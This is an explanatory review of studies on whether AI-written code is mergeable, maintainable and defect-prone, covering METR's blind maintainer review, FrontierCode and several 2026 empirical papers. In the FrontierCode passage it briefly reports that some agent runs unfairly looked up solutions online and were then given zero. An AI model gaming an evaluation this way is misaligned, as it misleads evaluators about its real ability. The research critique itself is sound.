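One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. METR judged the agent's function functionally identical to the human one. But the agent's version was longer, had redundant checks, and didn't use an existing function that already did part of the job.

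Four passing patches are too few to estimate a merge rate. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6 percent of the time. METR also points out that both projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually high standards. It thought the result partly explained the slowdown in its first productivity trial, which the tasks came from.

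### Blind review by maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a much larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. METR recruited two maintainers of the machine learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging in age from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis uses the 265 patches that passed the benchmark's tests and assumes that maintainers would have rejected any that failed.

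The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the old codebases. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how much progress it made towards a mergeable solution. METR did not tell them who had written it. The set included AI patches and 47 human ones, which were the original solutions to some of the same tasks. The projects had merged all 47.

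The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these human patches and wanted changes to the rest, even though their own projects had already merged them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the human rate. If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, its normalised score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50 percent. Test scores stay the same because every human patch passes the tests.

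On average, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the normalised acceptance rate, and 34.9 points higher than the raw rate. Normalisation divides the raw rate by 0.68, so the two gaps imply an average raw acceptance rate of about 23 percent (a/0.68 − a = 34.9 − 24.2, where a is the raw rate).

| Average over the five models | Raw | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
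| Attempts that maintainers would merge | 23% | 34% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. By these averages, the rejected share is about 60 percent before the adjustment and slightly over 40 percent after it. The trade publication LeadDev reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted figures.

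### How much the human baseline matters

Normalising makes sense if the 32 percent of human patches that failed review were good and the reviewers were merely inconsistent. There is some evidence for this. The maintainers rated the average human patch as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, so most of their objections were probably small.

Dividing by 68 percent also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 40 percent among passing AI patches would mean that about half of them were good, whereas METR's method gives 59 percent. And if the projects' standards have risen since they merged the human patches, reviewers' rejection of 32 percent of those patches reflects stricter standards rather than noise. The normalised score then compares AI code with what the projects used to accept, a lower standard than they apply now.

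The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the normalised gap would run from about 16 to 30 points, so it is very probably real, but its size depends heavily on the baseline.

The raw rate is the better measure of whether a maintainer would accept an agent's patch as it stands. The normalised rate is better for comparing agents with people, although that comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches are the final versions that the projects merged, and contributors can usually revise their work after a review.

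The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Normalised acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been state of the art on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls the trend suggestive, which seems too strong for a result based on five models.

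### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups. Some patches did not fix the problem in the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. A patch that doesn't fix the problem or breaks other code is a false pass, but poor quality may or may not violate a requirement.

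Audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest that about one in ten passing solutions is wrong. If so, wrong behaviour explains only a small part of the 60 percent that maintainers rejected, and the rest would come from code quality and inconsistent reviewing. This inference is rough because the audits covered other agents and maintainers may notice faults that auditors would miss.

The mix of reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4 had still made progress, because many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 and Opus 4 would rank about equal on test scores,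 with 61 and 60 passing patches, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

### The limits of the study

The reviewers could not run the automated checks that a project normally applies to every pull request, because those checks no longer worked on the old codebases. METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to ignore any missing tests. Ignoring missing tests favours the agents, because all four passing patches in the 2025 comparison lacked adequate tests. Blinding was also imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise an old human patch or guess from the style that an AI had written one.

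The agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt. When METR treated every passing patch that maintainers rated more than 80 percent complete as accepted, the raw gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Nearly a third of the gap consists of patches that needed only a little more work. An agent could probably have done some of that work in reply to a review comment, though a second round of review takes more of the reviewer's time. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

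The most serious limitation now is that the models are old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with newer models, and METR's *Notes*, a running list of its informal research, had no follow-up by mid-November 2026. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the old data and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, because a flat line predicted acceptance rates better than a rising one (error scores of 0.0100 and 0.0129). The difference is very small and based on only a handful of models, and the post concedes that nobody had measured the newer ones as carefully.

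The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A patch scores zero if it has any "blocker", a fault that would stop a merge. Other patches get a weighted score that includes style and readability. The agent receives the project's testing and style guidelines with the task.

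The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 percent on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 percent on a revised version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version also gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent, while no other model reached 30. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, scored 23.9 percent, so there is little sign that the company designed the benchmark to favour itself.

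These scores differ from merge rates because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts, about twice the raw acceptance rate in METR's study, on tasks that look considerably harder. This is good evidence that the newest models write mergeable code more often than those METR tested. But FrontierCode applies the maintainers' criteria using automated tests and a language model, without a maintainer reading each patch, so it can't show how large the gap between test results and human reviewers' decisions is today.

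Maintainers report mixed experiences. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests to his terminal library involve AI, and says that the fixes went from flatly wrong to roughly right over the past year. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) still sees a lot of AI code in the database project Apache DataFusion that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Both can be right, since the projects and their contributors differ. One contributor account opened 12 pull requests to DataFusion in under three hours.

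### What does acceptance measure?

Merge rates on GitHub are far higher than METR's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5 percent of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. But developers choose which jobs to give an agent and can discard bad results before anyone else sees them. Many merges also involve no real review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review.

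When people review pull requests, they judge more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites research on 659,501 pull requests in which an author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined 5,000 rejected pull requests from forks (separate copies of a project) and found technical concerns in only 17.3 percent. About a quarter duplicated work already in the project, and others did not fit its direction.

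Maintainers can also reject code because they suspect AI wrote it. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026), most maintainers gave no reason for rejecting low-quality AI submissions. Those who did gave reasons ranging from failed builds to "looks AI to me". The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale and somebody who would take responsibility for the code after the merge. However, people may be more open-minded in a survey than after reviewing a long queue of pull requests.

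METR's design removes most of these influences. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, and the project had wanted every task done. Its acceptance rates therefore measure the quality of the code much better than ordinary merge rates do. But they don't measure whether an agent can tell which changes are worth making, which is Lamb's main complaint.

### When is a style rule a requirement?

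The maintainers of an open-source project will have to change the code later, so their needs help define the requirements. Easterbrook's customer could insist on Java because its programmers knew no other language, and a maintainer can insist on readable code for much the same reason.

If a project has written a rule down where the agent can read it, the rule is a requirement, even if it is arbitrary. An agent has no good reason to ignore a project's choice of tabs or spaces, even though the choice hardly matters. In the 2025 comparison, METR instructed the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, and three of the four passing patches still had formatting or typing problems. However, a formatting error that a tool can fix in seconds should count for much less than a bug.

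Unwritten rules are harder. One FrontierCode task asked for a single function, LOG_WARNING, to handle every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the screen. The output was identical, but if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line would go there and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer rightly made this a blocker, because the task was meant to control all warnings from one place.

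A reviewer can defend almost any preference by saying it helps maintenance. An unwritten rule should count as a requirement only if the reviewer can name a likely change that would go wrong without it, and if a careful newcomer could have learned the rule from the task or the code. It also helps to ask whether another maintainer of the same project would object. METR could have tested this with its two scikit-learn reviewers, but it gave each patch to only one of them.

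An acceptance rate counts every rejection the same way, whether or not the code missed a requirement. Suppose the shop in the CSV example keeps all its error messages in one file for its translators, but Program B puts "There are no orders to export" directly in the export code. That message will stay in English when the shop adds a German version, so Program B has missed an implied requirement and a maintainer should reject it. But a maintainer might also reject a program that meets every requirement, only because he would have called a variable "orders" instead of "order_list".

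## Does AI-written code make software harder to maintain?

A maintainer who rejects working code because it is hard to read expects it to be hard to change later. Researchers have tested this expectation by tracking projects after they adopted AI tools, and by having developers and agents modify AI-written code. Their results conflict, partly because they measured maintainability in different ways.

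### How researchers measure maintainability

Maintainability is how easily people can change software to correct it, improve it or adapt it to new requirements. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality. Technical debt refers to shortcuts in design or code that make later changes harder.

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper asks for semicolons instead of commas in the CSV export. If the program defines the separator in one place, a developer can make the change in a minute. If it repeats the comma in 15 places, the developer has to find and change them all, and missing one breaks the file. Both versions export the same file today, so they pass the same tests.

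The most direct way to measure the maintenance burden is to time a developer who is new to the code while they change it. This is slow and expensive, so most studies use scores that a computer can calculate from the code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. Cognitive complexity also rises with nesting, which makes code harder to follow. A function with three "if" statements has a cyclomatic complexity of 4 whether they are in a row or nested inside each other, but its cognitive complexity is 3 if they are in a row and 6 if they are nested.

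Tools called static analysers calculate these scores without running the program. They also count duplicated lines and issue warnings about possible problems, from security holes to badly named variables. Some warnings are false alarms, and none of the scores measures how long a change will take.

Rework and review measure real effort more closely. Rework is the number of commits developers add to a pull request after submitting it, and researchers usually measure review by counting the pull requests each person checks. Both counts stop when the pull request is merged, but most maintenance happens afterwards.

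### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers searched GitHub for configuration files that give Cursor instructions about a project, and treated the date of the first commit to such a file as the adoption date. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had no such files but used the same main programming language and had similar histories of activity and growth.

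Cursor configuration files are an imperfect sign that a project uses Cursor. Some developers use it without creating one, so the comparison group probably includes a few users. A file also shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not that the whole team kept using it. Both errors would normally make the effect look smaller. In projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80 percent of all commits, warnings and complexity rose more than in the full sample, which suggests that the files track real use.

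In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added 281 percent more lines of code than they would have without it. The gain fell to 48 percent in the second month, and a study by He, Miller and colleagues found no significant gain after that, though warnings and code complexity stayed high.

The table shows the average change after adoption according to three versions of the difference-in-differences method. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

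| Outcome | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Separate estimate for each adoption month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6%* | +82.7%* | +53.6%* |
| Commits | +2.6% | +17.8%* | −0.7% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3%* | +18.5%* | −10.5% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% | +1.6% | −0.3% |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6%* | +26.0%* | −3.8% |

The main method produced the headline findings of 30 percent more warnings and 41 percent more complexity. Two-way fixed effects, an older method, can give biased estimates when an effect changes over time, as this one did. The method in the last column avoids that bias but shows no increase in either measure.

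He, Miller and colleagues suggest that this last method had too little data, because fewer than 100 projects adopted Cursor in many of the months. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method's standard errors rule out increases of more than about 14 percent in warnings and 20 percent in complexity, which contradicts the main estimates. The method also adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption, whereas the other two adjust for later changes, such as a rise in the number of contributors. Statisticians disagree about which approach is better, and He, Miller and colleagues advise caution about their findings on quality.

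Even if the main estimates are right, they don't show that each piece of code got worse, because warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase and tend to rise as a program grows. In a separate model that accounts for growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9 percent. He, Miller and colleagues conclude that much of the increase in warnings came from writing more code rather than worse code.

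Many of the warnings were also minor. In a sample that He, Miller and colleagues examined, warnings about naming conventions increased the most, from 12 to 33 new ones per project per month. A badly named variable can confuse a reader, but a 30 percent rise in warnings of this kind does not necessarily mean that the work increases by the same proportion.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that autonomous agents also raised code complexity and warnings, and sped up development meaningfully only in projects that were new to AI. This makes it more believable that AI tools increase complexity, although the size of the increase remains very uncertain.

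### Does complexity slow down later work?

The Cursor projects became more complex and their initial increase in development speed faded, but this does not show that complexity caused the slowdown. Developers usually add both code and complexity in a busy month, so a simple comparison could make complexity appear to speed up development.

He, Miller and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect using the generalised method of moments. They predicted each project's current complexity from its complexity two and three months earlier, then related that prediction to the number of lines added in the following month. They used past complexity because a sudden event this month, such as a developer going on holiday, cannot have changed it.

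They estimated that, other things being equal,

lines added next month ∝ (complexity this month)^(−0.718)

If complexity doubles, the number of lines added falls by 39 percent (2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61). He, Miller and colleagues report a fall of 64.5 percent, but they seem to have calculated 2^(0.718) by mistake. The same correction reduces their figure for a doubling of warnings from 50.3 to 33 percent.

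Under the corrected formula, complexity is a poor explanation for the lost speed. A 41.6 percent increase in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22 percent. In the same model, using Cursor multiplies the lines added by 2.84, so projects should still have added more than twice as many lines as before. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain, and He, Miller and colleagues agree that such an increase is unlikely.

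They think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in speed did persist in months when developers were still editing their Cursor files. This is only weak support, because any such month must include a commit, which selects for active months. Still, abandonment is a more plausible explanation than complexity for a gain that vanished within two months.

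The method can also mislead if a slowly changing factor affects both variables. For example, a nearly finished project has accumulated a lot of complex code and needs less new code. Lines added is also a doubtful measure of speed.

These results may not carry over to companies. Volunteers can drop a tool if they dislike it, but a company that has paid for licences may tell its engineers to keep using it, so the gain in speed and the growth in complexity might both last longer. On the other hand, many companies require reviews and tests that small open-source projects lack, and half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer.

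### Review and rework by core contributors

AI could move work from the people who write code to the people who check it, even if it doesn't slow a project down overall. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looked for this shift in 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft.

Xu and colleagues used the limited preview of GitHub Copilot that began in June 2021, when the tool was an autocomplete system. GitHub endorsed it for five languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not for others such as Java and C++. They compared projects in the two sets of languages for a year before and a year after the launch. They could not see who used Copilot, so they chose Microsoft's projects, whose contributors were the most likely to have access.

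Projects in the endorsed languages added 17.7 percent more lines and received 4.3 percent more pull requests. Rework, measured in follow-up commits, rose by 2.4 percent after adjusting for the number of pull requests. The monthly estimates grew over the year and reached 10 percent in one of the last months, so the average may understate the eventual effect.

Rework before a merge tends to prevent technical debt, although Xu and colleagues treat rework as a measure of it. If a contributor fixes a badly designed function during review, the project spends the effort immediately, and the next developer works with better code. An increase in rework could mean that submissions got worse, that reviewers got stricter, or both.

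Xu and colleagues divided 1,699 contributors into four groups by how many commits they had made before the launch, and called the most active quarter "core contributors".

| Change after the launch | Least active quarter | Core contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +43.5% | −19% |
| Pull requests submitted | +17.7% | no significant change |
| Pull requests reviewed | no significant change | +6.5% (p = 0.086) |

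The increase in reviewing is weak evidence of a heavier burden because it is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level and, by Xu and colleagues' calculation, amounts to about ten extra reviews a year for each core contributor. There is better evidence that core contributors spread their reviewing over about 5 percent more projects.

The fall in commits is statistically much stronger, but it does not establish the lower productivity in the paper's title. Core contributors did not submit significantly fewer pull requests, so they may have been packing the same work into fewer commits. The paper's figure of a 42.9 percent fall in their commits relative to other contributors is also a miscalculation, since the coefficient implies about 30 percent.

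Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern. Whatever tools they use, people tend to do less after an unusually busy year and more after a quiet one. Comparing core contributors with equally busy people working in the other languages would remove this effect. Xu and colleagues describe their results as relative to a control group, but their equations do not clearly include that comparison.

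AI plausibly gives experienced developers more code to check, and the longer reviews found at companies that adopted agents are consistent with this. But this study covers an autocomplete tool from 2021 and provides only modest support for the claim.

### When another developer changes the code

Borg and colleagues measured the maintenance burden directly by timing developers as they changed someone else's code. They ran the experiment in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers.

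In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. About half used AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. In the second phase, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution without AI. If AI had made the code harder to maintain, they should have taken longer to extend the AI-assisted solutions.

Borg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the time developers took to extend AI-assisted code and the time they took to extend code written without AI (p = 0.56). The 40 developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who extended the other code took 173 minutes. The quality of the code these developers produced did not differ significantly either.

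This is good evidence against a very large increase in maintenance time, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, so AI-assisted code could have taken up to about 22 percent longer to extend. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them only a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The times were also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many had to estimate how long they had worked.

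Borg and colleagues randomly assigned the later developers, which made those two groups comparable, but they let those who wrote the original code use AI if they preferred to. The group that used AI included more Java beginners. Any resulting bias probably worked against the AI-assisted code, which makes the lack of a slowdown somewhat more impressive.

The experiment could not test the effect of much larger amounts of code. The median AI-assisted solution added only 123 lines, compared with 166 for solutions written without AI, although one participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, most of them comments, tests and a styling library. Some participants relied heavily on AI to write parts of the code, but Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. Developers may find it much harder to extend a feature that an agent wrote alone, in a codebase full of such features.

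### When another agent changes the code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Agents also made the later changes to the code, so the comparison could cover 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two similar benchmarks.

For each task, Patel and colleagues took the human code and deleted the contents of the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent then rewrote the missing parts. They kept its version only if it passed the regression tests and still failed the evaluation tests, so that it behaved like the original on both sets of tests. The agent then tried to resolve the benchmark's issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent-written version.

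Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and equally well in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2 to 32.0 percent of tasks resolved on SWE-bench Pro. In 454 cases an agent succeeded with one version of the code and failed with the other. It succeeded with the human-written version in 64 percent of these cases, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected by chance.

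The average drop was about 4 percentage points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). We would expect this order if the agents' code was harder to work with, because refactoring usually depends more on how the existing code is organised.

Changes to how the code checked its inputs or handled errors helped to predict which starting point would succeed, while complexity scores did not. For example, an agent might write a function that returns an empty value where the human version would report an error. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. If this holds more widely, the complexity scores in the Cursor study may miss much of what makes AI-written code hard to change.

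However, the design favours human code in a way that has little to do with maintainability. The hidden tests come from a fix that a developer built on the original code. A test might expect a particular type of error only because the human code produced it, so an agent's version that handled the error differently, but just as sensibly, could fail. The original code may also have been in the models' training data. Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined to differences in input checks or error handling, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

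### Later changes to agent-written files

If agent-written code is fragile, developers should have to repair it often. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 open-source projects. The agents had added their files by July 2025, and the study tracked every change until the end of January 2026.

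Developers and agents changed the agents' files slightly less often than the human files (1,543 times compared with 1,695), and most of the difference arose in the first few months. Bug fixes accounted for 181 of the changes to agents' files and 284 of the changes to human files.

This is evidence against the idea that agent code needs constant repair, but the quality of the code may not be the reason for the result. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may hardly be used. The study also did not match the files by purpose. If people wrote the central parts of a program and agents wrote examples and helper scripts, the human-written files would need more changes even if both were equally well written.

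New features made up 22 percent of the changes to agents' files and 15 percent of the changes to humans' files. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the agents' first versions may not have covered all the requirements, but a commit labelled as a new feature could equally add something users thought of later. Telling the two apart would require the original request, which the study did not examine.

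People made 83 percent of the changes to the agents' files. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) gives similar figures of 86 percent for code written by the agent Devin and 89 percent for agent code produced under closer human supervision. Agents made 14 percent of the commits that modified Devin's code but about a quarter of the follow-up pull requests, so their share depends on whether commits or pull requests are counted.

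As long as people do most software maintenance, the most useful measure is the time a human developer needs to change agent-written code. Patel and colleagues did not measure it because they would have had to recruit many developers. Nobody appears to have used code from autonomous agents to repeat Borg and colleagues' experiment.

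## Does AI-written code have more defects?

Researchers use "defect" to mean anything from an unused variable to a crashed service, and they divide the defect count by lines, files, commits or pull requests. Two studies of similar code can therefore disagree about whether the AI-written code is worse.

### Four things called defects

| What people count | Example in the CSV export | Does it show an unmet requirement? |
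|---|---|---|
| Style warnings | The program defines a variable and never uses it | Only if the project has a rule against it |
| Incorrect behaviour | An address splits across two columns | Yes |
| Security weaknesses | A customer enters a name that begins with "=", and the spreadsheet runs it as a formula | Yes, if an attacker can exploit it |
| Failures in use | The export crashes on a busy Monday | Usually, but the cause may lie outside the code |

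Behaviour is incorrect only if it differs from what somebody needed, so incorrect behaviour always means an unmet requirement. A failure in use does harm, but it can also come from a broken server or a false assumption about the world, like the one about the bookkeeper's German spreadsheet.

Security weaknesses are harder to classify. Few specifications state that unauthorized users must not be able to run commands on the server, but everyone expects it. Scanning tools, however, look for risky patterns, some of which are harmless in context. For example, GitHub Copilot once wrote code that passed a fixed command to the operating system in an unsafe way. Nobody could exploit it as long as the command stayed fixed, but it would have become dangerous if a later version had added user input to the command.

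Mixing these categories can produce odd results. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) counts every warning from a style and error checker as a defect. By that count, human-written Python had 429,247 defects and ChatGPT's had 185,110, and more than half of the human samples were defective. The totals favour AI, but they are a very weak measure of whose code works, because the checker also flags style issues such as classes with too few public methods.

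### Defects per line and per requirement

Suppose two programs deliver the same 50 requirements. One has 40 defects in 10,000 lines, and the other has 60 defects in 20,000 lines.

| | Shorter program | Longer program |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 40 | 60 |
| Defects per thousand lines | 4 | 3 |
| Defects per requirement | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The longer program has fewer defects per line only because it uses twice as many lines to do the same job. Its users get the same features with 20 more defects. Defects per requirement is also an imperfect measure, because requirements differ in size, but an agent can't improve it by padding the code.

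Counting defects per pull request can make AI-written code look worse than it is. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis et al., 2026) found that the median AI-generated change at Google touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change. Even if every line were equally good, we would expect more defects in the larger change.

This is a problem for a widely repeated figure from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so profits if people worry about AI code. In December 2025 the company announced that AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. It had run its own reviewing tool on 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI ones and 6.45 in the human ones. A difference in pull request size could explain the whole gap. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists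 the press release alongside a blog post that has "bugs" in its title instead of "issues". An issue can be a formatting complaint, so the ratio is weak evidence about bugs.

### Static analysis of 302,600 AI commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) counted the problems that five AI assistants introduced in about 302,600 commits to 6,299 GitHub projects. The study included a commit if the author's name, email address or a note in the commit message identified one of the assistants.

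For each commit, they ran static analysers on the affected files just before and just after the change. They treated a warning as old if it appeared in both versions at about the same place. Without this matching, old warnings could be mistaken for new ones, because an agent that inserts two lines at the top of a file moves every old warning down by two. A new warning counted against the AI only if it was on a line the commit had changed. Warnings that disappeared counted as fixed.

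| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Share of commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| **All** | **484,366** | **100%** | **9.1%** |

Code smells are patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5 percent for GitHub Copilot to 14.8 percent for Gemini. All 484,366 issues came from about 9 percent of the commits, which introduced an average of 17.5 each.

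The correctness figures probably overstate the number of separate mistakes. More than four-fifths of the reported errors are undefined names, and an analyser can report the same missing definition each time the program uses the name. Some of these mistakes are serious. In Firecrawl, a tool that collects text from websites, the agent Devin wrote a call that passed a value named "cache" without defining it. The call crashed every time it ran, and a maintainer fixed it after 42 days.

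In another sense, the correctness figures are far too low. An analyser isn't given the shop's requirements, so it would find nothing wrong when Program A splits an address across two columns. It can catch code that contradicts itself, but most unmet requirements don't cause contradictions in the code.

AI commits introduced 439,817 code smells and fixed slightly more, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The method slightly favours AI because it ignores new warnings on unchanged lines, such as the "unused variable" warning that appears when an agent deletes the last use of a variable. It also counts every warning inside a deleted function as fixed.

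Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7 percent of the issues they could track were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3 percent) and those older than nine months (22.8 percent), so the remaining issues are not just recent ones that nobody has had time to fix. But an issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for another reason, so we can't conclude that developers noticed and repaired the other 77 percent. A manual check of 99 issues found that about 14 percent were false alarms, and that the label for whether an issue was still present was wrong about 15 percent of the time.

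These results don't show whether AI is worse than people, though people usually cite the study by Liu and colleagues for that comparison. If human commits in the same projects introduced an issue 12 percent of the time, Copilot would look good and Gemini poor, but if the human rate were 5 percent, all five assistants would look bad. The before-and-after method separates new warnings from old ones, but it doesn't measure how many warnings a person would have added while doing the same task. Liu and colleagues had a fair reason for leaving out a human comparison, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace and some commits counted as human would contain AI-written code.

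### A comparison with human files

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-generated files with human-written ones. They searched GitHub for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and collected 19,816. For each one, they chose two human-written files at random from the same project, in the same language and, where possible, within 20 percent of its length. They then ran CodeQL, a static analyser that checks code for errors and security problems.

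| CodeQL alerts per thousand lines | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 12.81 | 11.58 |
| Errors | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| Critical security alerts | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| High-risk security alerts | 0.934 | 0.464 |
| Medium-risk security alerts | 0.282 | 0.182 |

AI files had 11 percent more alerts per line than human files and almost exactly the same rate of errors. But the files were only partly matched by length. AI files averaged 257 lines and human files 193, so the AI code had over 40 percent more alerts and roughly 30 percent more errors per file. The comparison per file is the better guide if a typical AI file does the same amount of work as a typical human one, but nobody has checked whether it does.

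The gap also varies widely by language. AI-generated JavaScript had more than twice as many alerts per line as human JavaScript (13.98 against 6.25), while AI-generated Python had fewer than human Python (18.63 against 21.71). Because the overall gap is only 11 percent, a different mix of languages or a different choice of human files could reverse it.

Files whose authors credit an AI in a comment are probably unusual too. Most of these comments name ChatGPT, so the sample is better evidence about people pasting code from a chatbot than about today's agents. Some of the "human" files presumably contain uncredited AI code.

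Mao and colleagues also found that developers changed about 2 percent of the AI files within 90 days, compared with 0.3 percent of the human ones. The AI files were slightly more likely to get a follow-up fix within two weeks, but there was no reliable difference in how often developers undid the commits.

The extra changes to AI files may not mean that AI code needs more correction, because the human files came from very different commits. The average human commit in the comparison changed 345 files, while the average AI commit changed 93. A commit as large as the human average is often a bulk import of existing code, which people then leave alone. The extra changes could also be ordinary development, since people are probably still working on a file they have just asked ChatGPT to write.

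### Bug fixes

Looking for later bug fixes is a better way to find incorrect behaviour. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every line that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects over 13 months. When a later commit changed or removed a line, they recorded whether that commit was a bug fix, a new feature or something else.

Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the agents' lines and 2.7 percent of the human lines. In a comparison within the same project that adjusted for file type, bug fixes changed agents' lines at an estimated 51 percent higher rate. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 116 percent, so the true difference could be small or very large. Because the rate is per line, it would understate the difference per feature if agents used more lines for the same feature.

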